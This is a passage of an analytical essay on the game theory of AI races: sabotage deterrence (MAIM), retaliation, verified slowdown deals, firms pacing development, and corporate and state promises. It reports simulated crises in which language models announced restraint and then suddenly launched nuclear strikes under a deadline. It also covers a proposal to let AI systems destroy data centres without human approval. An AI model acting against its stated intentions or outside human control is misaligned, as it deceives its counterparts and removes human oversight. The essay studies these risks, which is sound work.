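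A vague line can deter B only if A can see at least some of what B is doing. Suppose A sees nothing and attacks with probability *s* whatever B does, and B loses 20 from an attack even if it is holding back. Holding back then gives B no protection, and racing is worth 100(1 − *sq*) more. B therefore races, and A, expecting this, attacks whenever *qL* is greater than *C*. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats a warning from his earlier work with two RAND colleagues about "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Inspections would let A limit its attacks to cases where B raced, which would give B a reason not to race. Hendrycks and Khoja also recommend inspections, and this part of their reply is stronger than their defence of ambiguity.

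### Whether sabotage would work

Delaney lists possible attacks in order of severity: cyberattacks on data centres, covert damage to cables and power connections, assassinations of researchers, conventional missiles, tactical nuclear weapons, and a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across the US. China is much less likely to use the more severe ones.

MIRI doubts that the milder attacks would stop a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they might notice interference and restore an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. AI hardware is also more varied than those centrifuges, and operators could switch it off once an attack began. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could rebuild its data centres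 or spread training over many sites. Mazarr thinks neither the US nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja stress how exposed current projects are. The hardware costs billions of dollars, and the data centres are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a state in a race wants to spend on AI.

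That is good evidence that sabotage could do a lot of damage, but *q* is the chance that it prevents A's loss. A six-month delay counts as success if A catches up in that time, but not if B resumes with its lead intact. The answer could also change as developers improve their defences, because the attacks still likely to work might be the ones most likely to start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence over racing but warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, creating a dangerously unstable situation.

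### Whether B would retaliate

Wildeford and Delaney think threats of escalation could deter the sabotage itself. The US said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might then prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, which in the game means *C* is greater than *qL*.

But B's threat to retaliate must be credible too. Suppose the game has a last move in which B, after an attack, either retaliates or does nothing. Suppose also that the operation itself lowers A's payoff by 10 and retaliation would lower it by another 100. The earlier figure of *C* = 30 then corresponds to a one-in-five chance of retaliation. If retaliation were certain, *C* would be 110 and A would never attack. But if retaliation would also lower B's payoff by 40, because it risks a wider war, and wouldn't bring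 the project back, B would do nothing. *C* would then fall to 10, and A's threat of sabotage would be credible at any *q* above 0.1.

B may have other reasons to retaliate. If part of the project survived, retaliation might prevent another attack, and a reputation for retaliating might discourage other states. B could also try to commit itself in advance, for example with the promise of massive retaliation that Wildeford and Delaney discuss. The commitment only has to make retaliation likely enough to deter A. At *q* = 0.6, a chance of retaliation above one half does this by making *C* greater than 60. Schelling's threats that leave something to chance can therefore be used to protect an AI project as well as to threaten one.

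It also matters whether B can tell who attacked. Wildeford and Delaney consider uncertain attribution a weakness of MAIM, while Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage can deter B even if nobody can trace the attack. In the game, secrecy helps A because B can't easily punish an unknown attacker. But it also makes an attack less useful as a signal, and Hendrycks and Khoja want early attacks to show B that A is prepared to go further.

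MAIM's defenders say that many critics blame it for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They argue that a bid for total dominance is the aggressive act, that sabotage is self-defence, and that governments will come to see it that way. Even if they're right, *C* depends on what B's government believes when the missiles land. Their better answer is to start with small attacks. An intrusion that costs A 2 and has a 5% chance of stopping the project is worth carrying out, since it averts an expected loss of 5. But B would still have a 95% chance of success. Threats of small attacks are credible but barely deter, so a determined B would have to fear large attacks to be deterred.

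Delaney's advice to governments depends on whether they want MAIM to work. Those that do could build data centres far from cities and military sites, which makes an attack less likely to escalate, and forgo the strongest cybersecurity, which makes sabotage more likely to succeed. Those that would rather race could protect their data centres, spread out their training and commit themselves to severe retaliation.

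### Striking before the loss

Once a nuclear attack has destroyed a country's cities, retaliating can't restore them, so the government may no longer want to carry out its threat. A may still gain from sabotage, because it happens before B has succeeded. But A has to act on a forecast, whereas a government that retaliates is responding to an attack that has already happened.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference. They describe MAIM as preemption, compare it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme, and say critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of retaliation. Mazarr thinks the difference makes MAIM less stable. MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM depends on both sides remaining able and willing to strike first.

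A also can't retaliate after B succeeds if that success would leave A powerless. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes this in its model of an AI race, where the loser has no credible second strike. B's expected date of success is therefore a deadline for A, and a state that has tolerated many small steps may behave differently as that deadline approaches.

*Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) reports a change of this kind in simulated nuclear crises at King's College London. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini, played the leaders of fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. They announced their intentions and then chose actions, which could differ from what they had announced. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually avoided escalation, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate further than it would. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026),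 Payne's full paper, describes this as a self-reinforcing pattern of losing. Under a deadline, GPT-5.2 suddenly launched large nuclear attacks. In one game, Gemini confidently predicted that GPT-5.2 would continue to show restraint, just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it.

The simulations also raise doubts about limited attacks as warnings. When a model used tactical nuclear weapons, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time, and no model ever chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. These were a few games between language models over territory and resources, so they are weak evidence of how governments would respond to sabotage of a data centre, but they do show why past restraint can be a poor guide to behaviour near a deadline.

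### When both sides fear the result

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), models the US and China as players in a prisoners' dilemma. They would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but the dominant equilibrium is for both to sabotage each other. Each side does better by sabotaging whatever the other does, so sabotage doesn't work as a threat that good behaviour can avert. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes to the model, and each makes the competition worse. In Myerson's version of the game, by contrast, repeated play can sustain cooperation.

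Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI or systems that escape human control. Such risks also affect the sabotage game. Suppose B's success would turn into a disaster with probability *d*, giving B a payoff of −100 instead of 100. At *q* = 0.6, B would hold back if *d* were above one quarter. Without any threat of sabotage, *d* would have to be above one half. Fear of the technology and fear of an attack can therefore together deter a state that neither would deter alone.

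The AI Futures Project, a research group, relies on both in *AI 2040*, a plan it published in July 2026. The plan recommends a US-China deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that it calls for a "verified slowdown". Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told 80,000 Hours in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that he and his co-authors see roughly a 5% to 20% chance that governments will do this or something like it.

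Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains how the plan would enforce the deal through "mutually assured compute destruction". The US would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. China would put its data centres in Canada and depend on messages from the US. If either country broke the deal, the other could shut down and destroy the violator's computing power.

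This design is meant to solve the problems of visibility and *q*. Companies would have to publish their research, and each country's data centres would be easy to destroy. But *C* would be enormous. Forethought expects that carrying out the threat would destroy both countries' data centres. To prevent a quick recovery, they would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy. With *L* = 100, even sabotage that always works is an empty threat if *C* is more than 100. A cheating state might also copy its models elsewhere before the attack, which would lower *q* again.

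The deal would allow computing power to keep growing while software progress paused. Forethought calculates that if the deal broke down in 2033, AI systems could improve themselves about 25 times faster than they could have without it, so a year of progress would take about two weeks. A government that spent several days deciding whether to wreck its own economy might decide too late. A new president also might not share the fears that led to the deal.

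Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would be a commitment in Schelling's sense, but it would leave nobody to stop an attack after a false alarm. The critique *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* argues that AI development offers no signal as clear as a missile launch on radar, and that a country less dependent on computing could trigger the destruction just to gain an advantage. One of the plan's authors replied that open research combined with the threat would still be a significant improvement on the current situation.

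## AI races and promises to slow down

A developer's promise to slow down, like a state's threat of sabotage, is credible only if the developer would still want to keep its word when the time came. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. Two months earlier, 1,386 employees of such companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Promises to slow down are empty only if racing adds little danger, or if rivals can't respond to a broken promise. Many people conclude that such promises are always empty because they think each developer does better by racing whatever the others do.

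### What a one-shot table can show

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose at the same time between a normal pace and an accelerated one. The first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most work, gets a payoff of *A*, and the other gets *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls from one half to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, the expected harm from a catastrophe.

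A country that breaks a mutual promise therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. With invented values of *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.25, the gain is 20. Both countries break the promise if *c* is 10, but if *c* is 30, each keeps it as long as it expects the other to. Mutual acceleration is an equilibrium in both cases, because a country whose rival accelerates loses *c* whatever it does.

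Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two countries, one of which starts ahead, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe would be harmful enough, pausing is best for a country even when its rival races. If it would be less harmful, both may race, both may pause if they trust each other, or the leader may pause while the other country tries to overtake it. The countries are most tempted to race when they are nearly level.

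These tables show whether a country would break a promise that its rival is keeping, but not whether the rival would then punish it, because the game has no later moves. Abraham and colleagues also present a repeated version, in which both countries accelerate permanently once either has done so, but they assume that the punisher would want to carry out the threat. With their payoffs, this assumption is usually right, because accelerating against a rival that is already accelerating improves a country's chance of being first and adds nothing to the shared risk. The assumption fails only if accelerating gives the country a much lower payoff in the years before AGI arrives.

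### A race in which rivals can respond

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which two firms each choose, at every moment, a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Each firm can see the other's progress. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above the threshold, a disaster that ends both firms' profits could happen at any time, and the risk stays the same or rises as that firm moves further above the threshold. When a firm races, its own profit grows at a rate α and its rival's shrinks at a smaller rate β.

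Suppose both firms start at the threshold and can either race forever or pace, which means moving together at speed *g*. In this invented example, firms discount the future at *r* = 0.2 a year, profits grow by α − β = 0.1 a year when both race, and *g* = 0.5. Above the threshold, the hazard of disaster is a constant *h* per year. Pacing halves the growth but avoids the risk, so it is worth 1/(0.2 − 0.05) = 6.67 times current yearly profit. Racing is worth 1/(0.1 + *h*) times current yearly profit, which is 7.69 at *h* = 0.03 and 5.56 at *h* = 0.08.

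This compares the firms' payoffs if they both do the same thing. To find out whether either firm would deviate, we need the two cutoffs that Fudenberg and Koh prove. They first consider equilibria in which speeds depend only on the current capabilities and the threshold.

- **If *h* is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), only racing is an equilibrium.** A firm that races forever faces the same risk as in a joint race, and a slower rival can only help its profits. At *h* = 0.03 it can therefore guarantee itself at least 7.69, so it would break a promise worth 6.67.
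- **If *h* is between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.** Slowing down together costs each firm (1 − *g*)(α − β) in growth. Slowing down alone costs (1 − *g*)α, because the rival's progress still hurts. The risk can justify the first sacrifice but not the second.
- **If *h* is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing isn't.** A firm in the lead would rather slow down for a while, even against a rival that always races.

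The lower cutoff in the example is 0.05, and the upper one depends on α. The table shows two cases with identical joint payoffs.

| | α = 0.14, β = 0.04 | α = 0.20, β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoffs | 0.05 and 0.07 | 0.05 and 0.10 |
| *h* = 0.03 | Racing | Racing |
| *h* = 0.08 | Pacing | Racing or pacing |

The more a rival's progress hurts a firm, the wider the range in which firms can get stuck in a race that both would rather avoid. Faster safety work makes pacing possible in more cases. If *g* were 0.8, the lower cutoff would fall to 0.02, and pacing would be possible even at *h* = 0.03.

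Firms' plans in a subgame perfect equilibrium can also depend on the whole history. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when *h* is below the lower cutoff, two firms that start level at the threshold race forever in every subgame perfect equilibrium, provided that *r* + *h* is greater than (α² + β²)/(α − β). This condition matters because patient firms might accept a loss now to gain a lead later. At *h* = 0.03, *r* + *h* is 0.23, so the result applies in the first column of the table, where the right side is 0.212, but not in the second, where it is 0.5. Permanent pacing is still impossible in the second case, but the theorem doesn't rule out more complicated patterns.

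The threat of a future race can support pacing now. Suppose both firms plan to pace until one of them races, and then to race forever. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat is credible, because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. Permanent pacing is then a subgame perfect outcome exactly when both firms prefer it to a joint race at every capability level they would pass through. Above the upper cutoff, a threat to race forever would not be credible, but the firms don't need it to sustain pacing.

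All this assumes that the firms aren't already above the threshold. If they are, they have to pause and bear the risk until safety catches up. At *h* = 0.08, they would rather race than pause for more than about 1.6 years, so a promise to pause for longer would fail even if each firm trusted the other.

The firms also have to notice a violation. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model internally and deploying it, during which the rival sees nothing. A firm that races in secret builds a lead that it keeps after the rival responds. With the numbers in the second column, pacing survives a delay of up to about 5.6 years at *h* = 0.08, but only about 8 months at *h* = 0.055. So hidden progress threatens pacing most when the firms only slightly prefer it. Outside evaluators who work inside the companies could shorten the delay, and a firm may gain by letting them in.

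### Why a shared catastrophe might not deter anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which David Tan first published in 2025 and revised in May 2026, reaches the opposite conclusion about risk, that the size of a shared catastrophe does not change the incentive to deploy first. In the model, whoever deploys AGI first pays a cost *I*. With probability π, the system is safe and the first deployer wins a prize *V*. Otherwise, both sides lose *D*. In an invented example with *V* = 100, π = 0.5, *I* = 10 and *D* = 200, going first is worth 50 − 100 − 10 = −60, while coming second is worth −100. Each side would rather deploy, at an expected loss, than let the other do it. If *D* were 2,000, both payoffs would fall by 900 and going first would still be better by 40.

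The loss from a disaster cancels because Tan compares going first only with coming second, assuming that the race is under way and that the rival will accelerate anyway. If neither side deployed, neither would lose anything yet, and π would rise as safety research continued. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's restraint can change what its rival does, so avoiding the disaster has value.

The models also differ in what happens after someone moves. Tan's game ends at deployment, and the loser gets almost nothing and can't retaliate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms keep earning, and either can speed up or pause again. If the loser in the example got 40% of the prize, going first and coming second would both be worth −80, so there would be no reason to hurry. Tan therefore recommends sharing the prize, along with making developers liable for harm.

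Developers' beliefs about who is safer can make a race worse. If a developer thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 50% chance, a larger *D* gives it more reason to go first. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk.

The two models may describe different stages of the same race. Today's companies sell competing products and can respond to each other's releases, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's model better. If everyone expects a last step after which the winner can ignore the rest, a threat to race later can't deter that step. Backward induction may then undermine the earlier promises too, as it does in the centipede game. How much weight to give Tan's result therefore depends on whether superintelligence would give one side such a decisive lead.

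### Races in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play companies in a two-player race. In each round, Safe development moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned the player about 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front won 100 points, but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

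The experiment found no significant difference in how often people played Unsafe at maximum risks of 60% and 90%, although the researchers had predicted beforehand that they would play it less often at 90%. People's general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either, but the rival's last move did. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe.

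The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Players who had just chosen Unsafe didn't show the same pattern. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these effects only after their predictions had failed. Since a setback hurt only the winner, the experiment didn't test whether a shared catastrophe deters people.

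Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same race with seven language models, using 60 sequences of play from each. The table shows how often people and six of the models chose Unsafe in the first five rounds. The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, chose Unsafe at a rate between those of the other two Gemini models.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
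| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

Falling behind had no consistent effect on how often the models chose Unsafe. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as risk-seeking, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last.

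It is also unclear how well the seven models followed the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test only to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that wasn't among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. A model with that weakness can't reliably respond to its position, and we don't know how many of the seven have the same problem.

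### Anthropic's promises

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the reasons, which were that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

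Anthropic's delay in training had begun before Amodei announced it, so much of the commitment is an action rather than a promise. Employees can see whether training has started, but rivals mostly have to take Anthropic's word. Starting early would damage the company's reputation if anyone found out, and Amodei named no other penalty. The delay is simple to keep because it doesn't depend on what rivals do. For the same reason, it gives them no incentive to slow down in return, whereas a promise to slow down only while they did would.

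Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making AI more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the promise in full. Like the delay, it doesn't require rivals to do anything. The waiting period is harder to check than the delay, because an outsider would have to know when training ended and what researchers did with the model afterwards. Anthropic called the wait an experiment, so it could drop the policy without technically breaking its word.

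The waiting period would probably delay superintelligence only slightly. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that superintelligence would arrive 37 days later if companies waited 14 days after each new model. The delay is short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Anthropic gives up little by keeping this promise, so it is believable even with weak enforcement. The same isn't true of the long slowdown that the AI Futures Project wants. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the group calls Amodei's 30 November post a step in the right direction, but says that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. That is far longer than the American lead over China, so it would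 probably require an international agreement.

Amodei wants legislation to go further. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's proposals, which include a speed limit on automated AI research and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Unlike the voluntary pledges, a law of this kind could let others observe violations, penalize them and bind domestic rivals at the same time, though it wouldn't bind Chinese developers.

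### Promises not to abuse a lead

A state that expects to win the race might instead promise not to use its advantage against others. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could make such a promise credible. They worry that a rival that fears for its survival might start a war before the US gains that advantage. The promise is hard to make credible because the US would have to keep it after becoming much more powerful, when breaking it might be most tempting.

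One way for a government to commit itself is to attach a penalty to later violations. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an aggressive government would gain 100 from crushing its rivals, while a restrained one wouldn't want to crush them. If breaking a public promise carried a reputational penalty of 20, the aggressive government would still gain 80 by attacking, so it would attack. The penalty has to exceed 100 to deter it. Patell and Guest doubt that the damage to a government's reputation could ever be that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to.

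Sunk costs, which a government incurs at once whatever it does later, work even less well. Suppose avoiding a war now is worth 50 to either kind of government. The aggressive one also gains the chance to win 100 by attacking later, so avoiding war now is worth 150 to it. It would accept any sunk cost that the restrained government would accept, so its rivals would learn nothing from seeing it do so. The sunk cost also wouldn't reduce the 100 it would gain by attacking.

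Even an honest promise may not last, because governments change and power may change the people who hold it. Patell and Guest therefore consider stronger commitment devices, such as keeping many American AI chips in another country, which could seize or destroy them if the US broke its promise. The US could still use the chips remotely. But the chips would have to be worth more than the gain from attacking, and a sufficiently powerful US might simply take them back.

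The promise doesn't have to be fully convincing. A rival may doubt that such a decisive advantage is possible, that the US will get it, or that the US would use it to destroy others. If it puts the first two probabilities at one half each and the third at 0.6, it sees a 15% chance of being destroyed. A rival that would go to war only above 10% would hold back if American restraint lowered its estimate that the US would use the advantage this way to just under 0.4.
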